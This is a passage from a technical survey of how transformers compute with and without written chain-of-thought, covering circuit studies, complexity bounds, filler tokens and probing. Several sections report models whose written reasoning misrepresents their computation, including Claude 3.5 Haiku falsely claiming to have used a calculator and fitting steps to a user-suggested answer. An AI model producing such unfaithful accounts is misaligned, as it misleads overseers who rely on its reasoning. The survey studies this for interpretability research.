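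s(t) = s(t−1) + x(t) mod 2,

where x(t) is the t-th digit. The final state is 1 if the number of 1s is odd.

For the input 1 0 1 1, the digits occupy positions 1 to 4 and an end-of-input marker occupies position 5. The model then writes one state at a time. At each position:

1. The head in layer 1 attends to the end-of-input marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The MLP in layer 1 works out which digit comes next by subtracting 5 from the current position and adding 1.
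3. The head in layer 2 attends to that digit and copies it.
4. The MLP in layer 2 combines the digit with the last written state, which is already in the residual stream because it is the current token.

| Current position | Current token | Digit to fetch | Value of digit | State written next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | End marker (counts as 0) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2nd | 0 | 1 |
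| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3rd | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4th | 1 | 1 |

The final state is 1 because the input contains three 1s. The last MLP needs only a table of four entries, one for each combination of state and digit, however long the input is. A network that made the same updates layer by layer in a single pass would need a copy of that table for every digit, just as answering a two-hop question directly requires a second copy of the facts.

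The trained models' attention followed this pattern closely on inputs of up to 32 digits. Accuracy stayed perfect when Cabannes and colleagues forced attention into the ideal pattern and removed all other routes, but it fell almost to chance when they removed either head's focus on its target. They also trained a model to copy digits and then retrained only its second MLP on parity. The retrained model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, which shows that the attention heads fetch the inputs in the same way regardless of the update rule.

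The circuit also transferred from a task that was easier to learn. Models that were first trained on multiplying the state by each input and adding 1, modulo 11, learned parity in under 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained only on parity.

Transformers can also solve parity without this circuit. A single-layer transformer learned to write the correct states. Some narrow networks did better with direct answers than with written steps, probably because adding up all the digits at once was easier than calculating positions. On the modulo-11 task, where the order of the inputs matters, two layers with written steps clearly worked best.

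### What a fixed number of layers can compute

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys work that describes the limits of a single forward pass by comparing transformers to circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input length n grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1.

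A transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision per number cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ in one forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that writing intermediate steps raises this limit. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for polynomially many steps.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
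|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little working memory |
| About n | At least every problem that a finite automaton can solve |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves to a new state after each. The parity calculation is an automaton with two states.

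*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T(n) gates by writing T(n) steps. Each step records the output of one gate, which later steps can read, so written steps can replace layers however deep the circuit is.

A transformer of fixed depth can solve parity if it has log n bits of precision for an input of length n. Attention can average all the digits, and an MLP can then work out from the average whether the number of 1s is odd. At constant precision the network can't solve parity, because once the input is long enough it can't distinguish a count of 500 from a count of 501. The survey by Pan and colleagues lists parity as unsolvable at fixed depth, which is correct for constant precision but not for log n bits.

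### Exact parallel algorithms

A transformer can simulate any finite automaton without using one layer per input symbol, even though the automaton reads the symbols one at a time. Each symbol defines a function from the old state to the new one, and the transformer can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, as in the parallel algorithm described at the start. Each round halves the number of functions, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 symbols.

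Some automata are easier still. For parity, the order of the digits doesn't matter, so one round of counting replaces the ten rounds of pairing. Tracking five objects as each symbol rearranges them is probably much harder, because the order of the rearrangements matters and no one knows a method that uses a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* tested transformers on this task. Without written steps, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five answers. Writing the result of each rearrangement greatly improved accuracy, especially in shallow models.

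The parallel method for chains of facts in a prompt also works by doubling. The first layer links Austin to Texas and Texas to Dallas. Each further layer doubles the length of the links, and a final layer reads off the answer. A chain of k hops needs about log₂ k + 2 layers. For 64 hops that is 8 layers, whereas the sequential method needs 65.

This method is much less useful for facts stored in a model's weights. The model can pass on a link from Austin only if Austin has a position in the prompt, and in the Dallas question only Dallas has one. The model would have to store the two-hop links in advance, which amounts to memorising the 100,000 answers in the storage example. Writing out the steps avoids this because it requires no composite links.

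### Unproved assumptions

Whether a single pass at log n precision is weaker than one with written steps depends on open questions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can solve. Showing that a single pass cannot simulate some automata requires the stronger assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Circuits in NC¹ use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow with log n. The five-object task is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed-depth solution to it would make TC⁰ and NC¹ equal.

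Researchers have proved gaps without these assumptions for more restricted transformers. For example, a constant-precision transformer cannot compute parity on long inputs in a single pass, but one that writes intermediate steps can.

In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described the classes beyond TC⁰ as believed, but not proved, to be larger. AI systems have since proved several major results in complexity theory. The most closely related is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, according to this result, circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix. The result does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹ or from P/poly. No one seems to have announced a proof of either separation by early December, though recent progress has been so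 fast that this could soon change.

### Why two hops should not be too many

These theorems all describe what happens when the input grows without limit while the number of layers stays the same, so none of them explains why a model fails on a question with only two hops. A two-hop question over a fixed set of facts has a finite number of possible answers, and even a very shallow network could store them all if it were wide enough.

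A two-hop lookup doesn't need many layers. Guo's three-layer transformer followed two hops in a prompt, and Wang's eight-layer transformer combined two stored facts. Cabannes and colleagues roughly estimate the limit for longer calculations by treating each attention layer as a formula that multiplies at most three inputs. L layers can then multiply up to 3ᴸ inputs, which is 27 for three layers. The estimate ignores the MLPs, but two hops are clearly far below any such limit for a model with dozens of layers.

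The theorems also apply equally to every two-hop question, but GPT-4o did far better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year, using the same number of layers for both. A better explanation for this difference is where the network stores each fact and whether training ever used that fact as a second hop.

Depth can still matter if a model identifies Texas late, but adding layers on top would help only if training stored the right facts in them. Writing out the intermediate step helps because it lets the model use the copies of those facts already in its existing layers.

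### Extra positions without content

A written step adds both content, here the word "Texas", and another token position at which the network can compute. Filler tokens, which improved direct answers in Greenblatt's tests, add positions without the content. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to find out how they use filler tokens.

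Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% on questions such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. On chained equations, where the prompt gives all the numbers, accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because those positions cannot attend to later text.

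Without filler, the position that produces the answer attends directly to the question, which receives 15.8% of its attention in DeepSeek's layer 40. With filler, the question's share falls to 3–4%, and the filler receives 13–18%. The filler positions attend to the question and to one another, so they act as a relay between the question and the answer position.

The logit lens shows part of what the filler tokens pass along. When the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number was most readable early in the filler and the second appeared later. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had looked up the facts but failed to add them.

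Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They copied the attention keys and values saved for the filler tokens in one problem into another problem that involved a different fact. With 100 dots, the answer to the first problem rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs. In the two-fact task, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the full effect, while replacing the other 41 had little effect.

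This is strong evidence that the filler positions carry specific intermediate results. But the model gave the transplanted answer in only 13% of cases for a single retrieved fact and 6.4% for chained equations. So the filler usually influences the answer without determining it, perhaps because the final position can still attend directly to the question.

Filler does not bring information back to the first layer, even when the model writes the filler itself, because a dot does not encode what the upper layers computed. Kimi K2.5, a related model, still improved from 28.7% to 39.2% on the equations when it wrote 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. Extra positions probably help by giving the model more chances to retrieve facts and hold them separately, since they add no layers for each dependent step.

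A comparison on the chained equations supports this interpretation. With filler, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers as in a direct answer, but were spread over more positions. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and does not prove that the two computations use different algorithms.

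### Hidden vectors in place of words

In latent chain-of-thought, the model feeds a vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. This lets information from the last layer reach the first layer again, but doesn't force the model to state a result.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a method of this kind called CODI. During training, the same network learns to solve problems with written steps and with a fixed number of hidden vectors, and a penalty pushes the two versions towards similar internal states just before the answer. Their main model had three layers and six hidden vectors. It had to apply the rule

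s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 mod 50

to a series of inputs and give the final state.

On two-hop problems, the model computed the bridge state and used it. Liang and Pan replaced the activations in one problem with those from another that had the same last input but a different bridge state. Doing this at the marker that opens the hidden reasoning made the model give the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first hidden vector and 71.5% at the second. By the sixth, the effect had disappeared, even though the bridge state was still readable with the logit lens.

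The marker comes before the first hidden vector, so the network had already computed the bridge state during its ordinary pass over the input. Here the hidden vectors seem to matter more for holding the bridge state than for computing it. The last input took a separate path directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with the bridge state.

Both bridge states usually appeared on three-hop problems. With four or more hops, only the last one or two bridge states appeared, even when the chain had 31 hops. Giving the model up to 20 hidden vectors did not make it compute more of the chain step by step.

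The arithmetic partly explains why the model can compress the early steps. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the earlier state is lost. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them loses some information. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few inputs. If the modulus is prime, no step loses information, and the model has to track the whole chain.

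The table compares three versions of the same small transformer on sequences of up to 32 tokens.

| Modulus | Written steps | Hidden vectors | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 43 (prime) | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |

Hidden vectors helped considerably when the model could compress the problem, but hardly at all when it couldn't. Written steps worked in most cases, although training can fail with them too, as the result for 43 shows. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a non-arithmetic task that let them choose how many steps discarded information.

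In theory, reasoning in hidden vectors can be at least as powerful as reasoning in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can do everything deterministic written reasoning can in the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds grows only with log n. A looped transformer updates every position in each round, so it can run the parallel algorithms described above. CODI adds only one vector at a time. The weak results on prime moduli therefore apply to CODI and the small models tested, and other forms of hidden reasoning may do better.

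Reasoning in words also seems to follow a more orderly sequence than reasoning in hidden vectors. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared written reasoning with CODI and Coconut, another method that feeds hidden vectors back in, using mathematical word problems and models with up to 4 billion parameters. Altering the internal state at the end of a written step mainly affected the next step. The effects of altering a hidden vector often skipped several steps, and in Coconut many went directly from an early step to the last one. This is probably because written training examples state one result at a time, while a hidden vector can carry several results at once and pass them to any later step.

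## Circuits active while a model writes its reasoning

A model that has written "Texas" may still take its next word from somewhere else, such as the question or an example in the prompt. In *How to think step-by-step*, the first circuit study of a pretrained model writing its reasoning, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to trace where each word came from.

### Ten predictions in one chain

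Dutta and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B logic puzzles about invented creatures. In one puzzle, jompuses are wooden, impuses are jompuses and Stella is an impus, and the model has to decide whether Stella is wooden. The prompt begins with six solved puzzles, and the model follows their format by writing five short sentences and an answer of true or false.

Because the creatures are invented, any shortcut has to come from the prompt or from text the model has already written.

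The study divides the five sentences into ten predictions, or subtasks. Some require the model to decide what to write about next, some to copy a fact, and two to infer a new one. The last column shows where attention heads collected the predicted word. It omits the solved examples, which some heads also used.

| Subtask | Text just before | Next word | Type | Source of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
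| 0 | (start of the reasoning) | Stella | Decide | Question |
| 1 | Stella is | impus | Copy | Question |
| 2 | Stella is impus. | Impus | Decide | Question |
| 3 | Impus is | jompus | Copy | Question |
| 4 | Impus is jompus. | Stella | Decide | Includes written text (few heads) |
| 5 | Stella is | jompus | Infer | Question and written text |
| 6 | Stella is jompus. | Jompus | Decide | Question |
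| 7 | Jompus is | wooden | Copy | Question |
| 8 | Jompus is wooden. | Stella | Decide | Includes written text (few heads) |
| 9 | Stella is | wooden | Infer | Includes written text |

Llama 2 7B got all the steps and the verdict right on only 35.9% of these puzzles. The pruning results below are relative to the cases the full model got right, so they show how the model succeeds but reveal little about why it usually fails.

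### The heads behind each word

Dutta and colleagues expected to find separate circuits for deciding, copying and inferring. They scored each of the model's 1,024 attention heads on all three. To score a head on inference, they replaced the outputs of all heads at a chosen word with averages from other prompts, restored one head, and measured how far the model's predictions recovered:

importance = (D(replaced) − D(restored)) / D(replaced),

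where D is the distance between the altered predictions and the original ones.

The three sets of heads overlapped heavily, and the heads chosen for inference worked well on all ten subtasks. The researchers could remove 475 to 663 heads, depending on the subtask, and keep 88% to 100% of the full model's accuracy. With 407 heads left, the model kept all of its accuracy on subtask 3 and 88% of it on subtask 7, although both subtasks involve copying a fact.

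About 400 heads is 40% of the model's heads, which is a lot for one circuit. Many of them probably do general work such as processing English, and a head used in two subtasks may do something different in each. The researchers also pruned the model separately for each subtask, so the result does not show that one set of 400 heads could generate a whole chain of thought.

They kept the heads whose scores were far above or below the average. This rule is strange because a very low score means that restoring the head made little difference. The main evidence for it is that it worked when they pruned the model.

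The lower and upper halves of the network seem to have different functions. In the lower half, heads move information between related words. A small classifier could predict from the vectors for two creatures whether the puzzle linked them, with accuracy peaking between layers 10 and 15. A linear classifier could not, so the vectors contain this information but not in a simple form.

To find the heads that write the answer to each subtask, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output and checked whether the right word ranked first. Several heads passed this test for every subtask, all of them in layer 16 or later. The method could partly explain this sharp boundary, because the logit lens may miss words carried by heads in earlier layers.

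### Tracing a word to its source

Dutta and colleagues worked backwards from each answer-writing head. They found the position the head attended to most, decoded the content there, and looked for earlier heads that had written it. They repeated this until they reached the first layer or the first token.

For "impus" in the first sentence about Stella (subtask 1), the study found seven answer-writing heads. Eight heads collected the word from the statement in the question that Stella is an impus. For "jompus" in the third sentence (subtask 5), the study found three answer-writing heads. Four heads collected the word from the question and four from the model's own second sentence, which repeats the same fact.

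The paper presents this as a strong answer to whether models use the reasoning they write. It shows that information from the written text reaches the heads that produce the next word. But the method tracks attention and decoded content without changing the question or the written text, so it cannot show how much the prediction depends on the text. Four heads attending to the question and four attending to the written text may not contribute equally to the prediction.

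### Reading the question is not a shortcut

A later paper, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), describes the result more strongly, as evidence of the parallel processing mentioned earlier, in which a shortcut runs alongside the written steps until the two converge in later layers.

The original study's ten subtasks stop before the verdict, so it provides no evidence that the model directly computes whether Stella is wooden. The parallel pathways it found all lead to the next word of the chain of thought. They meet in the upper half of the network only in the sense that several attention heads there write the same word.

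Some pathways start in the question, but this is not a sign of a shortcut. To write "Jompus is wooden", the model has to get "wooden" from the question, because it has not written the word yet. Iteration heads, which carry out a calculation strictly step by step, also fetch a new input from the prompt at every step.

The two inference subtasks are more ambiguous. The model can take "jompus" from the question or from its own copy of the same fact, and either would be part of a genuine lookup if it chose that fact because Stella is an impus. The position of the word does not show whether the model chose the fact for that reason.

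Reading from the written text could itself be the shortcut. In this format, each inferred sentence ends with the same word as the sentence before it. "Impus is jompus" comes before "Stella is jompus", and "Jompus is wooden" comes before "Stella is wooden". A model that repeated the previous ending would get both inferences right without working out anything about Stella. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) argues that a similar rule, copying a number by its position, is the main way small models take their answers from written arithmetic.

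Dutta and colleagues identify some pathways that depart from the correct method, running through heads that take the word from the solved examples, where it plays a different role. For instance, the last example before Stella's puzzle says that Wren is an impus. A head that took "impus" from there would find the right word only by coincidence, and would find the wrong one if Stella were a lempus. Such heads are mostly in the lower half of the network, and they become rarer as the chain goes on.

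These are shortcuts in the sense used here, but their effect on the output is unknown because the researchers did not disable them separately. A simple test would be to change Wren's species in the example and leave Stella's puzzle unchanged. If the score of "impus" fell, part of the original score must have come from the example.

### Three written calculations

Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs for three kinds of case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation, and compared the text with what happened inside the model.

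In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, which matches the step it wrote.

In another case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing, though the researchers caution that their method can miss computations. The guess may also have been partly informed, since the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

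In the last case, the problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model knew that it would next multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 combined to produce 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (In radians, the true value is about 0.755.)

Experiments on the model support this account. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at whatever number the user gave. On the square-root problem, the model always found the correct root and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

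The cosine case with the suggested answer is good evidence that a model can choose its final answer first and write steps to fit. But once 0.8 is in the text, the model may well read it and multiply it by 5 to get 4. If it does, the answer depends on 0.8 even though the model invented it, and changing 0.8 to 0.6 would change the answer. The graph shows how the model produced 0.8, but not whether the model then used it.

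The examples also don't show how often each kind of reasoning occurs. The researchers picked prompts where they already had a clear idea of what they would find, and they describe the setting as somewhat artificial. The graphs also can't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

Behavioural tests suggest that models often leave such influences out of their reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Such tests show that a hint influenced the answer, but not whether the model worked backwards from it as Haiku did.

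### Checking whole chains automatically

Tracing a single token by hand is slow, and a long chain of thought has hundreds of tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison. For each written sentence, the system selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed, then builds a small attribution graph around them.

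The system compresses these graphs into one vector per sentence and compares these vectors with others that represent the sentences as the model reads them. It treats a large mismatch across the chain as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The system outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets.

This makes circuit evidence usable on long chains but discards much of its detail. The score doesn't distinguish between a shortcut, a guess and a suggested answer as the source of the problem. The datasets also label chains by visible signs of unfaithfulness, so matching the labels doesn't prove that the system found the true mechanism. A useful check would be to run the system on cases like Haiku's two cosine problems, where researchers have already traced the cause.

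### Internal activity with and without steps

Other researchers compare the same model's activity under two prompts, one that leads it to write out steps and one that asks for a direct answer. Any difference in activity may come from the prompts rather than the written steps.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, tested two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on school maths problems. They trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features much as transcoders do, on prompts with three worked solutions and on prompts with none. They then copied features from runs with worked solutions into runs without them and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer.

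In the larger model, copying two features raised the log probability by more than 3.2, which makes the answer at least 24 times as likely. In the smaller model, copying features did not reliably help and often hurt. The larger model's features were also somewhat easier to interpret with worked solutions, scoring 0.056 on average against −0.013 without them. Both scores are close to zero on a scale where 1 is a perfect explanation.

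Chen and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes large models' internal processing more faithful. But they measured activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The worked solutions could have helped just by showing that the answer should be a number. Features chosen at random often worked better than those that differed most between the two prompts, which also makes it unlikely that the experiment isolated a reasoning circuit.

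In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared standard and step-by-step prompts in six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets. Step-by-step prompts activated fewer MLP neurons on questions with open-ended answers, but more on questions with a fixed set of options. So written reasoning does not always make a network's activity sparser, though the Pythia results might suggest that it does.

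The models were also more certain of their predictions when they wrote out the steps. This is partly expected, because a chain often contains the answer before the model states it as its final answer. After "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is", the model only has to copy the 5.

The same study found that models scored higher on maths problems when their output more closely followed the usual form of a worked solution. The correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across five models. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of written reasoning to this structure and little to the logical correctness of the steps. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, because they varied the structure by using prompts designed for other tasks, such as questions about sports, and those prompts may also have led the models to skip necessary calculations.

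### Moving a state from a chain into a direct answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) test what a model's activations contain while it writes out its reasoning. They save the activation vector at every token. They then ask the model the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replace the vector at the last position of the prompt with one of the saved vectors.

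Across 25 tasks, an average of 17% of the saved vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct answer. A linear probe could distinguish these "recovering" vectors from the "failed" ones fairly well, and the difference partly carried over to other tasks.

For each question, the researchers then averaged the recovering vectors (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻) and combined them into a single direction:

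d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻.

They rotated the vector at the last position to point along d before the model began its direct answer. The table shows average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written steps | 69% | 77% |
| Direct, rotated along the question's own d | 85% | 86% |
| Direct, rotated towards the failed average | 9% | 16% |
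| Direct, rotated along the average d for the task | 46% | 50% |

After the rotation, the models wrote 19 tokens per question on average, compared with about 200 or more for a full chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that a written chain is not the shortest route to the answer.

This conclusion depends on information the model would not have, because the researchers used the correct answers to sort the vectors. If the answer to a question is "yes", the recovering vectors are the ones that make the model answer "yes", so rotating towards their average will make it answer "yes" again. Accuracy on such questions can therefore be high even if the vector contains no reasoning.

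The average direction for a task contains no such hint about individual questions and gave no benefit. The researchers also trained a system to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and accuracy stayed at the level of direct answers. A good control would be to choose a wrong answer for each question and sort the vectors by whether they produce it. If the rotation then led to the wrong answer just as often, the direction would encode an answer rather than a way of solving the task.

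This objection is weaker for arithmetic, where a vector is unlikely to produce the right number by luck. But on these problems the rotated models wrote short calculations of about 40 to 65 tokens. The rotation seems to have made them start a brief chain despite the instruction to answer directly. So the experiment shows that much of the wording in a chain is unnecessary, but not that the models could solve the problems without intermediate results.

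### Redundant pathways and incomplete accounts

Barez and colleagues use results like these to argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. A transformer computes many things in parallel, but a chain of thought describes one sequence of steps. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 is 144, apply a method for finding roots, and recognise a similar problem from training, all in one forward pass, but mention only one of these in its chain of thought.

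Deleting a step from the written reasoning may leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally does what that step describes, because redundant pathways can compensate for one another (the "hydra effect").

The general argument is sound, but some of its evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper credits Dutta and colleagues with the view that a written chain is a selective and often lossy projection of the model's computation, but their paper contains no such argument. The parallel pathways they describe also don't necessarily mean that the chain omits anything. Some heads read "jompus" from the question and others read it from the model's copy, but both copies state the same fact, which the written sentence describes correctly.

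Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two kinds of feature. Some retrieved the approximate result of adding numbers of about that size, and others did more exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This is good evidence that models can misdescribe their own processing. But the model gave this description after answering, so it is weak evidence about steps that a model writes before answering and can then read.

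The Dallas question would be a clearer case of an omitted pathway. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" while a direct association also raises the score of "Austin", the text leaves out a cause of the answer. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation, so this chain would be unfaithful if the association were critical.

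A chain of thought that omits part of the model's computation can still contain steps that the answer depends on. Suppose the written "Texas" adds 6 to the score of "Austin" and the direct association adds 2. Changing "Texas" to "California" then changes the answer. If "Texas" adds 2 and the association adds 6, the model still answers "Austin" after the same change. The chain omits the association in both cases, but the answer depends on the written step only in the first.

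Barez and colleagues accept this distinction. They call a chain "causal" if the activations behind its steps affect later steps and the answer, and say that such a chain gives partial transparency even when it is incomplete. They describe the text of a chain that omits a shortcut as "lossy, not false". They object to trusting a chain without testing it. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 sampled papers on chain-of-thought contain methods or safety arguments that rely on the assumption that the text reflects the model's internal computation.

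The redundancy argument also applies better to some questions than to others, because a second pathway can replace the written steps only if it can reach the answer. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's tests, Llama 3.1 8B solved 0.4% of multi-step arithmetic problems directly and 66% with written steps. A direct route can explain few of those successes. On film recommendations, the model scored 63% directly and 53% with steps, so it has another way to answer and may rely on it even while it writes.

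Even on the arithmetic problems, where writing out the steps helps, the model may not use every step as written. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models trained on random or corrupted reasoning performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. The extra tokens can help even when their content is wrong, as filler tokens do. A model that writes out its steps can therefore be accurate even if only a few of the words matter.

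## Whether the answer is present before the steps are written

If a model has a direct path to the answer alongside the written steps, a probe may find the answer in its activations before it writes the first step. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* defines reasoning as post-hoc when the model computes an answer before its chain of thought and that answer causally influences the final one. A probe can test only the first condition, so finding the answer early does not show that the written reasoning is a rationalisation.

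### Yes-or-no questions

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. The model decides whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, or whether a statement about the order of three objects fits the given clues.

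Each prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the residual stream at that final colon. They averaged the vectors for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine similarity between w and the vector at the colon. The AUC measures how well this score predicts the model's final answer. It is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models.

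| Task | AUC before the first step | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69% | 78% |

On anachronisms and social norms, the model's final answer was almost fully predictable before it wrote the steps, and writing them barely helped. Answers on logical deduction were less predictable, which Cox and colleagues attribute to models working them out while writing. That is plausible, but the steps helped about as much on sports questions as on logical deduction, even though the sports answers were much easier to predict in advance. So a model can lean towards its final answer before it starts writing and still benefit from the steps.

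### What steering adds

To test for causal influence, Cox and colleagues took questions the model had originally answered correctly and added a multiple of w to the residual stream at every token the model wrote, to push it away from the correct answer. This changed the answer in more than half of cases.

That figure needs a baseline, because a model guessing between two possible answers would be wrong half the time. Random directions of the same length also changed answers, at rates that levelled off near 50%. Steering along w always worked better, and the gap was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where random directions had less effect.

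In one steered chain, the model redescribed "telling on people" as whistleblowing and concluded that it was appropriate. A direction that only favoured the word "yes" would be unlikely to make the model invent a supporting premise. However, when Cox and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to classify the steered chains, it classified 108 of a random sample of 200 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Many of the changed answers therefore came with generally damaged reasoning.

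The edit also continued while the model stated its answer, so it may have changed the answer directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that w can influence the final answer, but not that the early answer normally does so. A better test would be to edit only the vector at the colon and then let the model write freely.

The finding extends to multiple-choice questions. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models from three families mark each option as correct or incorrect at the end of its text. Steering that signal led them to invent reasoning for the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

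### Arithmetic worked out during writing

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, A = ?". The model restates the equations, writes "B = 5", substitutes it and finishes with "A = 6". They trained a linear probe for each combination of variable, layer and token position, and counted a value as computed once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy.

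In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain read B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. During the chain, accuracy rose to 100% for B and 97.4% for A. All nine models tested followed the same pattern. Probe accuracy for B passed the threshold only in the equation "B = 5", and accuracy for A only in "A = 6".

The score for A before the chain was 17.8% in several unrelated models, which suggests that the probe always predicted the most common digit. The score for B ranged from 29% to 67% across the models, so something about B is readable early. But in a version of the problem with an extra equation that the answer didn't need, the unneeded variable was almost as readable before the chain (43.7%) as B was (47.7%). The early signal may therefore have little to do with solving the problem.

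Kudo and colleagues also patched activations after the model had written its chain. Patching activations in the chain could change the final answer, but patching those in the question could not, so the final "6" depends on the written steps. They did not examine whether an early answer influenced what the model wrote.

### A copied digit that looks like a result

A probe that reads B before the chain may only be reading the digits that produce it. Consider two prompts that differ in a single digit:

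- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, A = ?
- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 1, A = ?

Even if a probe at the final question mark outputs 5 for the top prompt and 4 for the bottom one, it may not have found B. It could produce the same outputs if the model had only carried copies of the digits forward, because the 2 in one prompt and the 1 in the other are enough to tell the prompts apart.

A linear probe can even do the addition itself. If the activations hold separate copies of the two digits, d₁ and d₂, the probe can score each possible total s as

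score(s) = s × d₁ + s × d₂ − s²/2,

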